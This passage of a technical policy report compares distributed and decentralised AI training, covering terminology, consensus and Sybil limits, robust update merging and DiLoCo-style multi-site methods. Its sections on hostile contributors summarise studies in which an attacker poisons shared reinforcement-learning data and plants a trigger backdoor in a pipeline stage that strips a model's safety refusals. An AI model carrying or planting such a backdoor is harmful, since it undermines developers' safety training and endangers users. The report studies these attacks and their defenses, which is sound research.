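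The same gap appears in the five test cases. The hospitals in case B, the volunteers in case C and the peers in case D all belong in the lower right cell, because many parties contribute machines from many places. The cell therefore groups B and C, where one party can end the joint training by refusing to merge updates, with D, where no party can.

The chart's label also leaves unclear who counts as a contributing party. Suppose a developer rents chips from five cloud companies and trains one model on all of them, so that no company sees the size of the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this tactic compute structuring. If the cloud companies are the contributors, the run goes in the decentralised cell, but by definition it is distributed, because the developer coordinates it. Kryś and colleagues would presumably count only the developer.

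Asking a third question, whether anyone coordinates the run, would resolve most of this. It would separate case D from INTELLECT-1 and the volunteers of Pluralis-8B, and group the run on five rented clouds with other centrally coordinated training.

### Many owners in one building

The question mark on the chart stands for many parties contributing machines in one location. Kryś and colleagues call this scenario hypothetical and give no example.

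Under their definitions, decentralised training does not require distance, so a hall full of independently owned machines with no coordinator would qualify. If the owners appointed a coordinator, the hall would fit neither definition, because its machines are not physically distant. The single question mark therefore covers two arrangements that an official would have to handle differently.

Independent owners might have a good reason to keep their machines in one building. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, each training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange of updates over the internet takes 60. Machines that exchanged updates after every step would spend only 4 of every 64 seconds training, or 6.25 percent of the time. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would raise this to about 97 percent, but the copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges. Owners who shared a building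 could exchange updates after every step over fast local cables, but they would all depend on one landlord for power and access.

Outside AI, the clustered cryptocurrency nodes that Szeląg and colleagues mention may already belong in the empty cell, and no technical barrier prevents a group of AI developers from building a system that belongs there too.

### One phrase for a company and a crowd

Before Kryś and colleagues proposed their definitions, at least one policy writer had used the words the other way round. In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball defined decentralized training as a developer training a model across several data centers. He knew that some people called this "distributed training" but thought the label imprecise, since all training on more than one chip is distributed computing.

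Ball and Kryś and colleagues start from the same observation, but Ball keeps the old meaning of "distributed" and needs another word for training across sites, while Kryś and colleagues discard the old meaning so that they can reuse the word. Ball would call a run by OpenAI across several of its data centers decentralized, and Kryś and colleagues would call it distributed.

Ball's definition suited the article's argument about rules that apply when a customer uses more than a set amount of computation at one facility. A developer could stay below the limit by dividing a run among several sites, and it matters little for that purpose who owns them. But Ball also raised the extreme possibility of training that resembles Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend spare computing capacity to simulate how proteins fold. The same phrase then covers both a single company and a crowd of volunteers.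 A reader objected in a comment that training on laptops is very different and suggested "multi data center training" for Ball's main subject. The reader's term is better because it implies only what Ball's definition requires.

The research group Epoch AI has used "decentralized training" in both senses. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) sketches a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The sites would work as a single cluster for one company. Its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) acknowledges that most people who hear the phrase think instead of small data centers or individuals pooling their spare computing power.

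The later article adds "over the internet" to mark the difference. This helps somewhat, because large companies usually link their sites with dedicated fiber and volunteers cannot. But the phrase describes only the connection and doesn't specify who owns the machines. The article also first presents a company's linked data centers as a form of decentralization, then soon afterwards counts large data centers on a dedicated fiber network as "centralized" compute that governments can easily track. Both descriptions are defensible, since the sites are spread out and the ownership is concentrated, but a reader could miss the switch.

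Confusing the two senses can lead to large errors. Epoch AI calculated that the 10-gigawatt design could perform a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations in about 100 days. The largest pretraining runs over the internet that it knew of in December 2025 had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, at least 80,000 times fewer. Epoch AI thought it technically feasible for a company with its own fiber network to match the largest conventional runs through decentralized training, but unlikely that people pooling computers over the internet would do so before 2030.

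The journalist Lynette Bye uses an even broader definition in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), where decentralized training means splitting the work across several servers or data centers. Two servers in one rack would qualify, so this is almost the old technical meaning of "distributed". The claim in the title depends partly on ownership, because two researchers told Bye that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computation. The claim would be weaker for a network with thousands of owners, which Bye treats as impractical for the largest models. Bye also helped edit both Epoch AI articles, so the three pieces are not independent evidence of how common the usage is.

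Kryś and colleagues cited Bye's article as an example of using the two words interchangeably, but the practice has continued since their proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Kryś and colleagues on startups that train by "decentralised methods across continents", then lists the governance challenges of "distributed training". It also reports the skeptic Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", which uses "distributed" in its oldest and broadest sense. A reader cannot tell from this wording whether the governance challenges come from the distance between machines or from the number of owners.

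### A decentralized design and a decentralized run

Companies that build open training networks often apply the two words to different things. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* uses "distributed training" for the technique and "decentralized infrastructure" for Psyche, a network that anyone can join. These uses are fairly close to the senses in this report. However, one party can still control a network that is open to everyone, as in the Pluralis run. Nous Research puts Psyche's coordination on a blockchain, so whether Psyche is decentralized depends on who controls the blockchain and the software that uses it.

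"Decentralized" can also describe a design's purpose. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) presents a "decentralized training protocol" that divides a model into blocks and has each worker train one. A coordinator or a group of peers publishes a block's current weights, workers train the block separately, and the coordinator or peers average the updates that arrive in time.

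Toth and Oprisa ran one test on six graphics chips in a single eight-chip machine, with two chips training each of three blocks and a coordinator averaging the results. They state clearly that this was one physical machine with local coordination, and they also ran tests on three machines connected over the public internet. On the chart by Kryś and colleagues, the single-machine test would fall in the same cell as Grok 3. The protocol may one day serve many independent owners, but readers can't tell from the word "decentralized" who controlled any particular run.

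### Federated learning under both labels

Federated learning has been called both "decentralized" and "distributed" for longer than internet-scale training has. Van Steen and Tanenbaum call it decentralized because the data cannot move. Many specialists instead choose the label by whether there is a central server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) uses "fully decentralized" only for learning in which the clients communicate directly with one another. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) uses "decentralized federated learning" for much the same arrangement, which resembles the gossip learning in case D.

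The phrases "decentralized federated learning" and "centralized federated learning", a label that Szeląg and colleagues found in the research literature, both make sense if the adjective describes only the merging step. Under the textbook's definition, the first would be redundant and the second a contradiction. But when the adjective describes only merging, readers can't learn from the word "centralized" who holds the data in a federated network, even though that may be the reason the hospitals chose federated learning.

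A system with no central server can still have someone in charge. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that engineers have considered fully decentralized algorithms for scaling up training inside data centers, where one company may own every machine. It adds that a central authority may still set up the learning task in a peer-to-peer network. That authority might, for example, choose what the model learns to predict without handling any of the updates.

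Designers may also drop the server for reasons unrelated to authority. *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Pouwelse and colleagues, 2025) presents Plexus, a system built because a central server is sometimes unavailable, impractical or too expensive. In experiments with up to 1,000 nodes, Plexus cut the time to reach a given accuracy by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 and communication by a factor of 15.8 to 292, compared with conventional decentralized algorithms. Those algorithms also have no server, so the figures do not measure the effect of removing one.

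A single label is inadequate for the hospitals in case B because control changes hands during a training run. Each hospital has control while it trains on its own scans, the server's operator has control during the merging step, and each hospital controls its own copy of the model once training ends. Szeląg and colleagues allow for such changes by assessing a system at one moment and treating its phases as separate structures.

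Control also depends on who the participants are. Suppose the nodes are phones instead of hospital computers, and the phone maker runs the server and writes the training software that runs on each phone. The data never leave their owners' devices, so the system would still count as decentralized in the textbook. But a hospital's technical staff can examine the training software and refuse to run it, while most phone owners can do little more than turn a feature off. The phone maker therefore has much more control over its network than the hospitals' server operator has, although both systems use federated learning with one server.

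### Translating the terms

Two further terms help avoid the confusion. In multi-site training, one party trains a model across several distant data centers. Multi-party training uses machines that belong to several independent owners, with or without a coordinator. The table restates each usage in these terms and in the working senses of "distributed" (shared work) and "decentralized" (independent authorities).

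| Source | Original term | Meaning in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| Demazeau and Müller | Distributed AI | Agents solving a shared problem, whoever owns the machines |
| Demazeau and Müller | Decentralized AI | Autonomous agents that may have separate goals, whoever owns the machines |
| Kryś and colleagues | Distributed training | Usually multi-site training; read literally, also multi-party training with a coordinator |
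| Kryś and colleagues | Decentralised training | By definition, multi-party training with no coordinator; in their examples, multi-party training that may have one |
| Hyperdimensional | Decentralized training | Mainly multi-site training |
| Epoch AI | Decentralized training | Multi-site or multi-party training, depending on the context |
| Transformer | Decentralized training | Distributed training of any kind |
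| Nous Research | Decentralized infrastructure | A network open to any participant, which may or may not be decentralized |
| Toth and Oprisa | Decentralized protocol | A distributed design intended for many owners |
| Van Steen and Tanenbaum | Decentralized, of federated learning | Distributed, with data that cannot be moved; one party may still control the merging |
| *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* | Fully decentralized learning | Distributed, with no central server; one party may still own the machines or set the task |

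## Theorems and attack tests on untrusted participants

Only some of the limits researchers have proved for distributed systems concern decentralization. Limits from crashes and slow messages apply to any distributed system, including one company's own data centers. Limits from lying apply only where some participants may be hostile or corrupted, and the limit from false identities applies where strangers can join.

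### Crashes and lies

A node with a crash fault follows its program until it stops for good. A node with a Byzantine fault may do anything, such as sending different answers to different nodes. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some are traitors.

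The nodes in this research must reach consensus. All the working nodes have to settle on one value, and if they all start with the same value, they have to settle on that one. A training network needs consensus whenever its nodes must act on a common decision, such as which machines are members or which updates count in a round. The hospitals in case B don't need to reach consensus among themselves because they accept whatever the server decides, which works as long as the server is running and honest.

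The number of nodes required to tolerate faults depends on how reliably messages arrive. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) compares three conditions. In a synchronous network, messages arrive within a known time limit. In an asynchronous network, they may take arbitrarily long. In a partially synchronous network, either a limit exists but is unknown, or a known limit holds only after some unknown moment. The internet is closest to a partially synchronous network. The table gives the smallest number of nodes that can tolerate f faults.

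| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No minimum: any number of faults is tolerable | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, signed messages | No minimum: any number of faults is tolerable | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

To see where 2f + 1 comes from, suppose four nodes must tolerate two crashes. If two nodes receive no messages from the other two, they must decide alone, because the others may have crashed. But the others may still be running behind a slow link, in which case they also decide alone and may reach the opposite decision. With five nodes, a decision can require agreement from three, and five nodes cannot split into two groups of three.

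Liars raise the requirement because a liar can support both sides. With three nodes, one of them a liar, a decision can require at most two supporters, since the third node may stay silent. The liar can then support one decision with one honest node and the opposite decision with the other. With four nodes, a decision can require three supporters. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and since at most one of those is the liar, at least one is honest and will not support both decisions.

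The puzzle of the generals shows how signatures can help. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but a second lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander or the second lieutenant is lying. If orders carry signatures that nobody can forge, the second lieutenant cannot invent one, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders leaves proof of it. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages solve the problem for any number of traitors, provided that messages arrive and the generals can detect a missing one. When delays are uncertain, however, Dwork and colleagues found that signatures no longer reduce the number of nodes required, so an internet-wide network needs 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f traitors even with perfect cryptography.

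The bound also holds for approximate agreement. If the generals can't sign their messages, more than two-thirds of them must be loyal even when they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

These bounds don't depend on who owns the nodes. In case A, three data centers that replicate a decision over links with uncertain delays can tolerate one site crashing, but not one site sending false messages. A company that trusts its own sites needs only three. To protect the decision from an intruder who controls a whole site, it needs a fourth site or an arbiter outside the three.

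### When messages can take any amount of time

The "impossible" column of the table comes from a theorem that people sometimes take to be about decentralization. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that in a fully asynchronous network, no protocol can guarantee consensus if even one node may crash. This holds even though the proof assumes that every message arrives exactly once and uncorrupted, and that no node lies. The nodes have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use time-outs, and they can't tell a dead node from a slow one.

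The proof shows that the nodes can remain undecided forever. A state is "open" if the nodes could still end up at either 0 or 1. At least one starting state must be open. If none were, one could line up the starting states so that neighbors differ in a single node's input, and the outcome would flip from 0 to 1 between two neighbors. If the node whose input differs there crashes at once, the remaining nodes have the same inputs in both states, so they must reach the same outcome from both, which contradicts the flip.

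Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the state open. By repeating this step, the network can eventually deliver every message without the nodes ever reaching a decision.

Under the theorem, a protocol can still guarantee that its nodes never reach contradictory decisions, but it cannot also guarantee that they will finish. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice, and suggested adding assumptions about timing or requiring only that the protocol finish with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of the nodes are running at the start and none stop later. The protocols of Dwork and colleagues add timing assumptions. Their nodes never disagree, however late the messages are, and they reach a decision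 once the delays stabilize.

The theorem applies to one company's data centers as much as to a network of strangers. Single ownership helps in practice because an engineer can declare a silent site dead, disconnect it so it can't return with a conflicting decision, and tell the other sites to continue. This is consistent with the theorem because the engineer in effect acts as a time-out from outside the system. In case D nobody has that authority, so the peers must agree in advance when to stop waiting. The theorem is no reason to think that a decentralized AI system could not coordinate, or that a centralized one always will.

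### Counting strangers

The consensus bounds assume that the nodes are distinct, which is false if one party can join under many names. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

Suppose 100 honest peers run a protocol that needs 3f + 1 nodes to tolerate f Byzantine faults. If one person joins under 50 names, the network appears to have 150 members, enough to tolerate 49 faults. But that person controls 50 of them, so the protocol's guarantees no longer hold.

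A network can try to limit false identities by making each applicant prove that it has resources of its own. It might ask applicants to answer within a short time, store a large amount of random data or solve a computational puzzle. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can pass as ρ members.
- If the tests are not simultaneous, one machine can take them in turn under an unlimited number of names.
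- If members can vouch for newcomers, a large enough hostile group can vouch for an unlimited number of false ones.
- If honest members do not coordinate the timing of their tests, even a weak attacker can show a different name to each group of them.

A network could therefore keep out false identities only if its members had nearly equal resources and all ran their tests at the same moment. Douceur considered neither condition realistic at large scale.

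The Covenant run illustrates the first limit. It required at least eight B200 chips per participant, so someone with 80 could have supplied the hardware for ten participants. Such a requirement makes false identities expensive, but it does not show that the participants are independent.

Douceur's result matters little in case A because the company bought and installed its machines and can count them from its own records. The hospitals in case B also know one another, often through contracts, even though none of them controls the others. The vulnerability comes from permissionless entry, so a decentralized system with a fixed list of members does not have it. In case C, the coordinator can check identities, but a hardware check like the one in the Pluralis run shows only that a machine is real, not whether its owner has 20 others taking part.

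An open network that appoints an identity authority becomes less decentralized, because everyone must then trust that authority. This dependence can be easy to miss. Douceur describes a storage system that identified its nodes partly by their internet addresses and so relied on the organization that allocates those addresses. A proposed change to the addressing rules would have undermined the system's security.

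### Why averaging fails with one liar

Consensus makes nodes agree on a value, but that value can still be bad. In training, the merged update must improve the model, and most systems merge the nodes' updates by averaging them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine node.

Suppose ten nodes each send an update for one weight in a model. Nine compute honestly and send +1, and one sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1, so a single node moves the weight in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is still +1.

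The proof generalizes this arithmetic. If the server multiplies each node's update Vᵢ by a fixed nonzero weight λᵢ and adds the results, a hostile node n that knows the other updates can produce any merged result U by sending

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

In the example, every λ is 0.1 and U is −1, which gives −19. Changing the λs does not help unless the server sets the liar's λ to zero, which requires knowing who the liar is.

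The theorem applies only to fixed weighted sums, so it does not cover nonlinear rules such as limiting values before averaging or taking the median. If the server limited every number to between −1 and +1 before averaging, the liar could reduce the mean only to 0.8, and the model would still move in the right direction. The median in the example would stay at +1 with as many as four liars.

Real updates contain billions of numbers, and Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum that compares them as wholes. With n nodes, of which up to f may be hostile, the server proceeds as follows:

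1. It measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it takes the n − f − 2 nearest other updates and adds up the squares of their distances. This sum is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

With ten nodes and f = 1, each score uses the seven nearest neighbors. An honest update of +1 has seven identical neighbors and scores 0. The −19 update is 20 away from all of its neighbors, so it scores 7 × 20² = 2,800 and is not selected. Using only near neighbors guards against collusion. If the score covered every other update, some hostile nodes could shift the overall center by sending extreme values while another sent a value at the new center and was selected.

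Krum works if n, the number of nodes, is greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of dishonest nodes. Ten nodes can therefore include at most three dishonest ones. The proof also assumes that the server is reliable and that the honest nodes' updates are random samples centered on the same correct answer, with limited spread. Comparing every pair of updates takes a lot of computation, since doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the comparisons.

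A convergence proof for a rule of this kind does not guarantee a good model, because it shows only that training will settle somewhere. The Pluralis position paper *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) notes that attackers have made models "effectively useless" despite such proofs. Limits are also tighter for peers training without a server. The paper cites a method for them whose proof covers only cases where at most 9.09 percent of nodes, or one in eleven, are hostile.

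### Honest nodes with unusual data

Robust merging rules discount outliers, but an outlier may come from an honest participant. Suppose the −19 comes from a children's hospital whose patients need the opposite correction from the adults in the other nine hospitals. The median is still +1, so the model learns nothing from the children's data. The server receives the same numbers as in the attack, so no merging rule that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two situations.

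*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that existing robust rules fail on heterogeneous data even without an attacker, because they repeatedly discard updates from the minority. The paper proposes averaging the updates in small groups before applying the rule. This makes the inputs more alike but spreads an attacker's influence. With ten nodes, one attacker and groups of two, the attacker contaminates one of the five averages, so the contaminated share of the inputs rises from 10 to 20 percent.

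Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much unusual data costs. They describe the differences among honest nodes with two numbers. G measures how far apart the nodes' preferred updates remain even when the model is at its best for all of them together. B measures how much the differences grow as the model moves away from that point. They proved that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee unless the hostile share satisfies

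f / n < 1 / (2 + B²)

The limit is the familiar one half when B is 0, but it falls to one third when B is 1 and to one sixth when B is 2.

Even below that limit, some error is unavoidable. Allouah and colleagues proved, for a mathematically simple class of learning problems, that it is at least proportional to

G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

With ten nodes and B = 1, the fraction is 1/7 for one liar and 3 for three liars, so tripling the number of liars multiplies the minimum error by 21. The proof constructs two situations in which different nodes are honest but the server receives the same reports, so any model that suits one situation is wrong for the other. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar construction and also finds a minimum error, which grows with the difference in data and with the square root of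 the share of hostile nodes.

Later work has reduced these limitations but not removed them. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that common rules, including Krum, still typically need nodes to have similar data. It also reports that mixing updates before applying a rule takes more computation and can lower the share of hostile nodes the rule tolerates.

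Federated learning is the most exposed to this problem, because differences in the hospitals' data are usually the reason for connecting them. The problem is much smaller when a coordinator gives each volunteer a random share of one large text collection, since honest volunteers then compute similar updates.

### Hostile contributors to language models

Contributors to a shared language model don't always send whole updates. In some forms of reinforcement learning they exchange only text, and in pipeline parallelism they pass on intermediate results. Krum and the median don't directly apply to either kind of message. In two recent tests, researchers at several universities and Gensyn, a company that develops decentralized training, examined what a hostile participant could do in these settings.

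In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested reinforcement learning with four nodes, one of them hostile. Each node used a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer math or coding problems, shared its answers, and trained on the pooled answers. A program gave full marks to any answer with a correct final result in the right format, even if the answer also contained unwanted material. The researchers tried two defenses. In the first, each honest node ran incoming answers through its own model and rejected any that contained a word fragment outside the model's 50 most likely choices. In the second, a separate model with 14 billion weights judged whether each answer was correct and free of malicious content.

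| What the honest models learned to do | Effect without a defense | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Make a specific arithmetic error | About 90% | Did not stop it | Worked only after about 50 training steps |
| Use an outsider's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

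Blagoev and colleagues write in their abstract that the defenses prevent everything except the long answers. That is true only of the two defenses taken together, and the arithmetic error spread for a while under the judge before the honest models unlearned it. The judge also accepted only about 75 percent of high-quality honest solutions, so a network using it would discard about a quarter of its good work. The attackers did not try to fool either defense, but a real attacker probably would.

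When all the nodes answered the same problems, the attack failed if only a very small share of them were hostile, but when each node chose its own problems, reducing that share made little difference. A coordinator that assigns the problems therefore removes one of the attacker's advantages but increases central control.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on pipeline parallelism. They divided a Llama model with 1 billion weights into four stages and trained it further on conversations about finance. One hostile participant held the second stage and saw neither the model's input text nor its output text. The participant tried to implant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

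After ordinary training, the model gave safe replies to about 80 percent of harmful requests. After the attack, it gave safe replies to only 6 percent of harmful requests that included the trigger. The model learned its finance task almost as well as it did without the attack, so its developers would have had little reason to suspect one. When Ersoy and colleagues gave the model additional safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 percent of harmful requests. They did not test a defense designed for this attack.

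The result is worrying, but the set-up favored the attacker in two ways. The hostile participant knew the original model and which layers it would hold. Each stage also had only one holder, so nobody had an honest copy of the second stage to compare with the altered one. In the Pluralis run, several nodes, including the company's own, held each middle stage. The tested model had only 1 billion weights, so the test doesn't show how well the attack would work on a much larger one.

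### Checking contributed work

A network can also check the work itself before using it. Checking is more urgent when participants are paid because, as Long points out, they can profit by sending fake results without doing the computation. A good check has to catch this kind of cheating as well as sabotage.

The most direct method of checking a node's work is to give the same task to two nodes and compare the results, but this uses half of the network's capacity. The two nodes must also be independent, since one person with two identities can return the same false result twice. A node can exactly reproduce text that another node generated if both have the same model, the same random seed and software that gives identical results on different machines. Blagoev and colleagues think this would be a perfect defense in their setting, but did not build it.

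Spot checks take less computation than rechecking every task. If a network rechecks a random 5 percent of tasks, it has a 92 percent chance of catching a lazy node that fakes 50 tasks, but only a 14 percent chance of catching a saboteur who corrupts three. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks damage training within a few steps, so a random check may come too late. Spot checks are therefore better suited to catching people who cheat for money than to catching saboteurs.

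Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis propose a statistical check for pipeline parallelism. Trusted verifier nodes sit between the stages and keep a running average of the signals that pass through. If a worker's signal is too far from the average, the verifier flags it. A worker is banned immediately for an extreme deviation and after five violations for smaller ones. Behaving well for 100 steps removes one violation.

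The main test used a model of 0.6 billion weights and 128 workers, eight at each of 16 stages. Two of every eight workers were hostile, and only a quarter of the hostile workers acted at the same time. Without an attack, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, ended at 3.82. Under the most damaging attack, it ended at 11.76 without verification and 3.81 with it. In a harder test, three of every eight workers were hostile, and all of them started at the same time with a mixture of methods. The loss on the same data ended at 3.83.

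The verifiers missed some attacks completely, including four ways of tampering with the error signals that stages send backward. The loss in those runs ended between 3.89 and 3.99, so the damage was modest. Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a worker who stays below the detection threshold can move the result only by an amount proportional to that threshold. In one test on a larger model, five of every eight workers the verifiers flagged were honest.

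The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted barely changed the model's loss on ordinary text but removed most of its refusals when the trigger was present, so an attack can make a model much less safe with little effect on loss. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attacks meant to disrupt training, and neither their experiments nor their proof shows that the verifiers would catch a backdoor.

The method also requires fewer than half of the workers at every stage to be hostile, which the experiments guaranteed by placing a fixed number of hostile workers at each. If the 32 hostile workers in the first test had joined stages at random, the chance of at least one eight-worker stage having four or more of them would have been over 80 percent. Larger stages make this much less likely. With 100 workers at each of 16 stages, a formula from Dolatabadi and colleagues allows about 528 hostile workers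 out of 1,600 while keeping an honest majority at every stage with 95 percent confidence. But that calculation is based on the number of workers, so it isn't reliable for a network that cannot detect false identities.

Someone also has to run the verifiers. The method assumes that the verifiers are honest, that honest workers hold the first and last stages, and that only honest workers take part while the verifiers learn what normal signals look like. A coordinator can arrange this in case C, but in case D the peers would first have to agree on whom to trust, which is the problem the check was meant to solve.

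Federated learning adds another obstacle, because a checker would need a hospital's private scans to repeat its computation exactly. Even a perfect check of the arithmetic would not reveal mislabeled scans.

### The risks that remain with one owner

Single ownership reduces these risks but does not remove them. Researchers began studying Byzantine faults in training partly because of ordinary failures in systems with one trusted owner. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and unevenly distributed data, and Allouah and colleagues add software and hardware bugs. When a faulty chip silently produces wrong numbers, as in the Gemini 2.5 run, that is a Byzantine fault even though nobody intends harm.

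A single owner has better ways to respond to a fault than a group of strangers does. It can inspect any machine, install verifiers it trusts, and restore a copy of the model saved before the fault. It also has fewer people to guard against. However, an intruder who steals one administrator's password may gain control of every site at once, and a rule that tolerates the compromise of a third or half of the nodes is useless when all of them are compromised. Independent owners with separate passwords and staff are less exposed to this failure.

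Owning the machines also does not protect a developer from bad data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers attackers who insert malicious examples at successive stages of a model's later training, including the stages meant to make it safe. These examples can create a backdoor much like the one in the pipeline experiment. A developer that owns every chip could still receive them if it collects training examples from outside, even though its machines would be computing correctly.

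## Training runs across sites and across owners

Connections between sites are much slower than those within a site, whether a company is linking its own distant data centers or a group of strangers is pooling their computers. To work around this, both Google and open networks of contributors have trained models with methods descended from one that Google researchers published in 2023.

### The cost of exchanging updates

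A model with 10 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 20 gigabytes. An update contains one number for every weight, so it is just as large. At 100 megabits per second, a machine needs about 27 minutes to send it.

Suppose each training step takes 5 seconds and sending an update takes 27 minutes. A machine that sent an update after every step would spend about 0.3 percent of its time training. If it sent one every 500 steps, it would train for 42 minutes between updates, raising the share to 61 percent. Compressing each number in the update from 16 bits to 4 would cut the sending time to under 7 minutes and raise the share to 86 percent. These figures leave out the time needed to receive the merged result.

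The problem gets worse as models get larger. Epoch AI considered training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) over home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second. Each exchange at full precision would take about 8 days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo step by step

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method whose name stands for "Distributed Low-Communication". A node in this method can be a single machine or a whole data center. Each round has four steps:

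1. All k nodes start with the same shared weights, θ(t−1).
2. Node i trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data and ends up with the weights θᵢ(t).
3. Each node's new weights are subtracted from the shared ones, and the differences are averaged.
4. An "outer optimizer", a second rule for changing weights, applies the average to the shared weights.

In symbols:

Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)]

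θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))

The merging rule in the Covenant run is the simplest case, in which the outer optimizer subtracts a fixed multiple of the average. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past averages and gives older ones less influence:

v(t) = μ v(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η [Δ(t) + μ v(t)]

With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.4, values that Google's later papers use, an average difference of 0.06 in the first round lowers a weight by 0.046. If the second round's average is also 0.06, the weight falls by a further 0.065, because the two averages have the same sign. If the second average is −0.06 instead, the weight rises by only 0.026. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that persist from round to round and damps those that don't. In the 2023 tests, plain averaging performed poorly by comparison.

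Two older methods are special cases of DiLoCo. It becomes federated averaging, the standard way of merging models in federated learning, when the outer optimizer is plain averaging. If the nodes instead merge after every local step (H = 1) and each uses stochastic gradient descent, the result is ordinary data parallelism. A hospital network and a company's chip cluster can therefore run versions of the same algorithm that differ mainly in how often the nodes merge.

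The main experiment used eight nodes, a model of 150 million weights and H = 500. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism, which used the same computation and 500 times as much communication. A single node that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

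The nodes could also merge every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 with only a 2.9 percent rise in perplexity. Results were similar whether each node had a random sample of the text or its own kind of text. The largest model tested had only 400 million weights, so the results suggested the idea was worth pursuing but gave little evidence about whether it would work for a large model.

### Smaller exchanges and nodes that don't wait

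DiLoCo made exchanges rare, but each one still involved the whole model, and every node had to stop until it finished. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model into fragments and merged one at a time. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the nodes merge the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The nodes keep training while a fragment travels and blend in the merged version when it arrives. Each number in an update takes only 4 bits.

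In a simulation, Douillard and colleagues estimated the connection speed that would let nodes spend 95 percent of their time computing. For models of 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 respectively. A larger model doesn't necessarily need a faster connection, because its steps take longer and leave more time for sending. The actual training runs used two nodes and models of up to 4 billion weights.

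One slow or broken node could still hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem. Groups of chips called learners train at their own speeds and send fragments to a central program, the syncer. The syncer merges whatever has arrived once a minimum number of learners have reported, though it can wait briefly for more if there is time to spare. A learner that fails misses some merges and catches up later.

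The syncer gives more influence to learners that have done more work. Each learner's share in the average is proportional to

tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

Suppose two learners each take four steps between merges. One processes 8 million tokens, and the other, which has lost half its chips, processes 4 million. Their scores are 8 × 2 = 16 and 4 × 1 = 4, so the damaged learner counts for a quarter as much.

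On a mixture of faster and slower chips, the model scored 25.7 on a set of image tasks when the syncer merged as soon as one learner reported, and 37.6 when it waited for all eight. When the syncer waited briefly for others to report, the model scored 37.0 and no chip sat idle.

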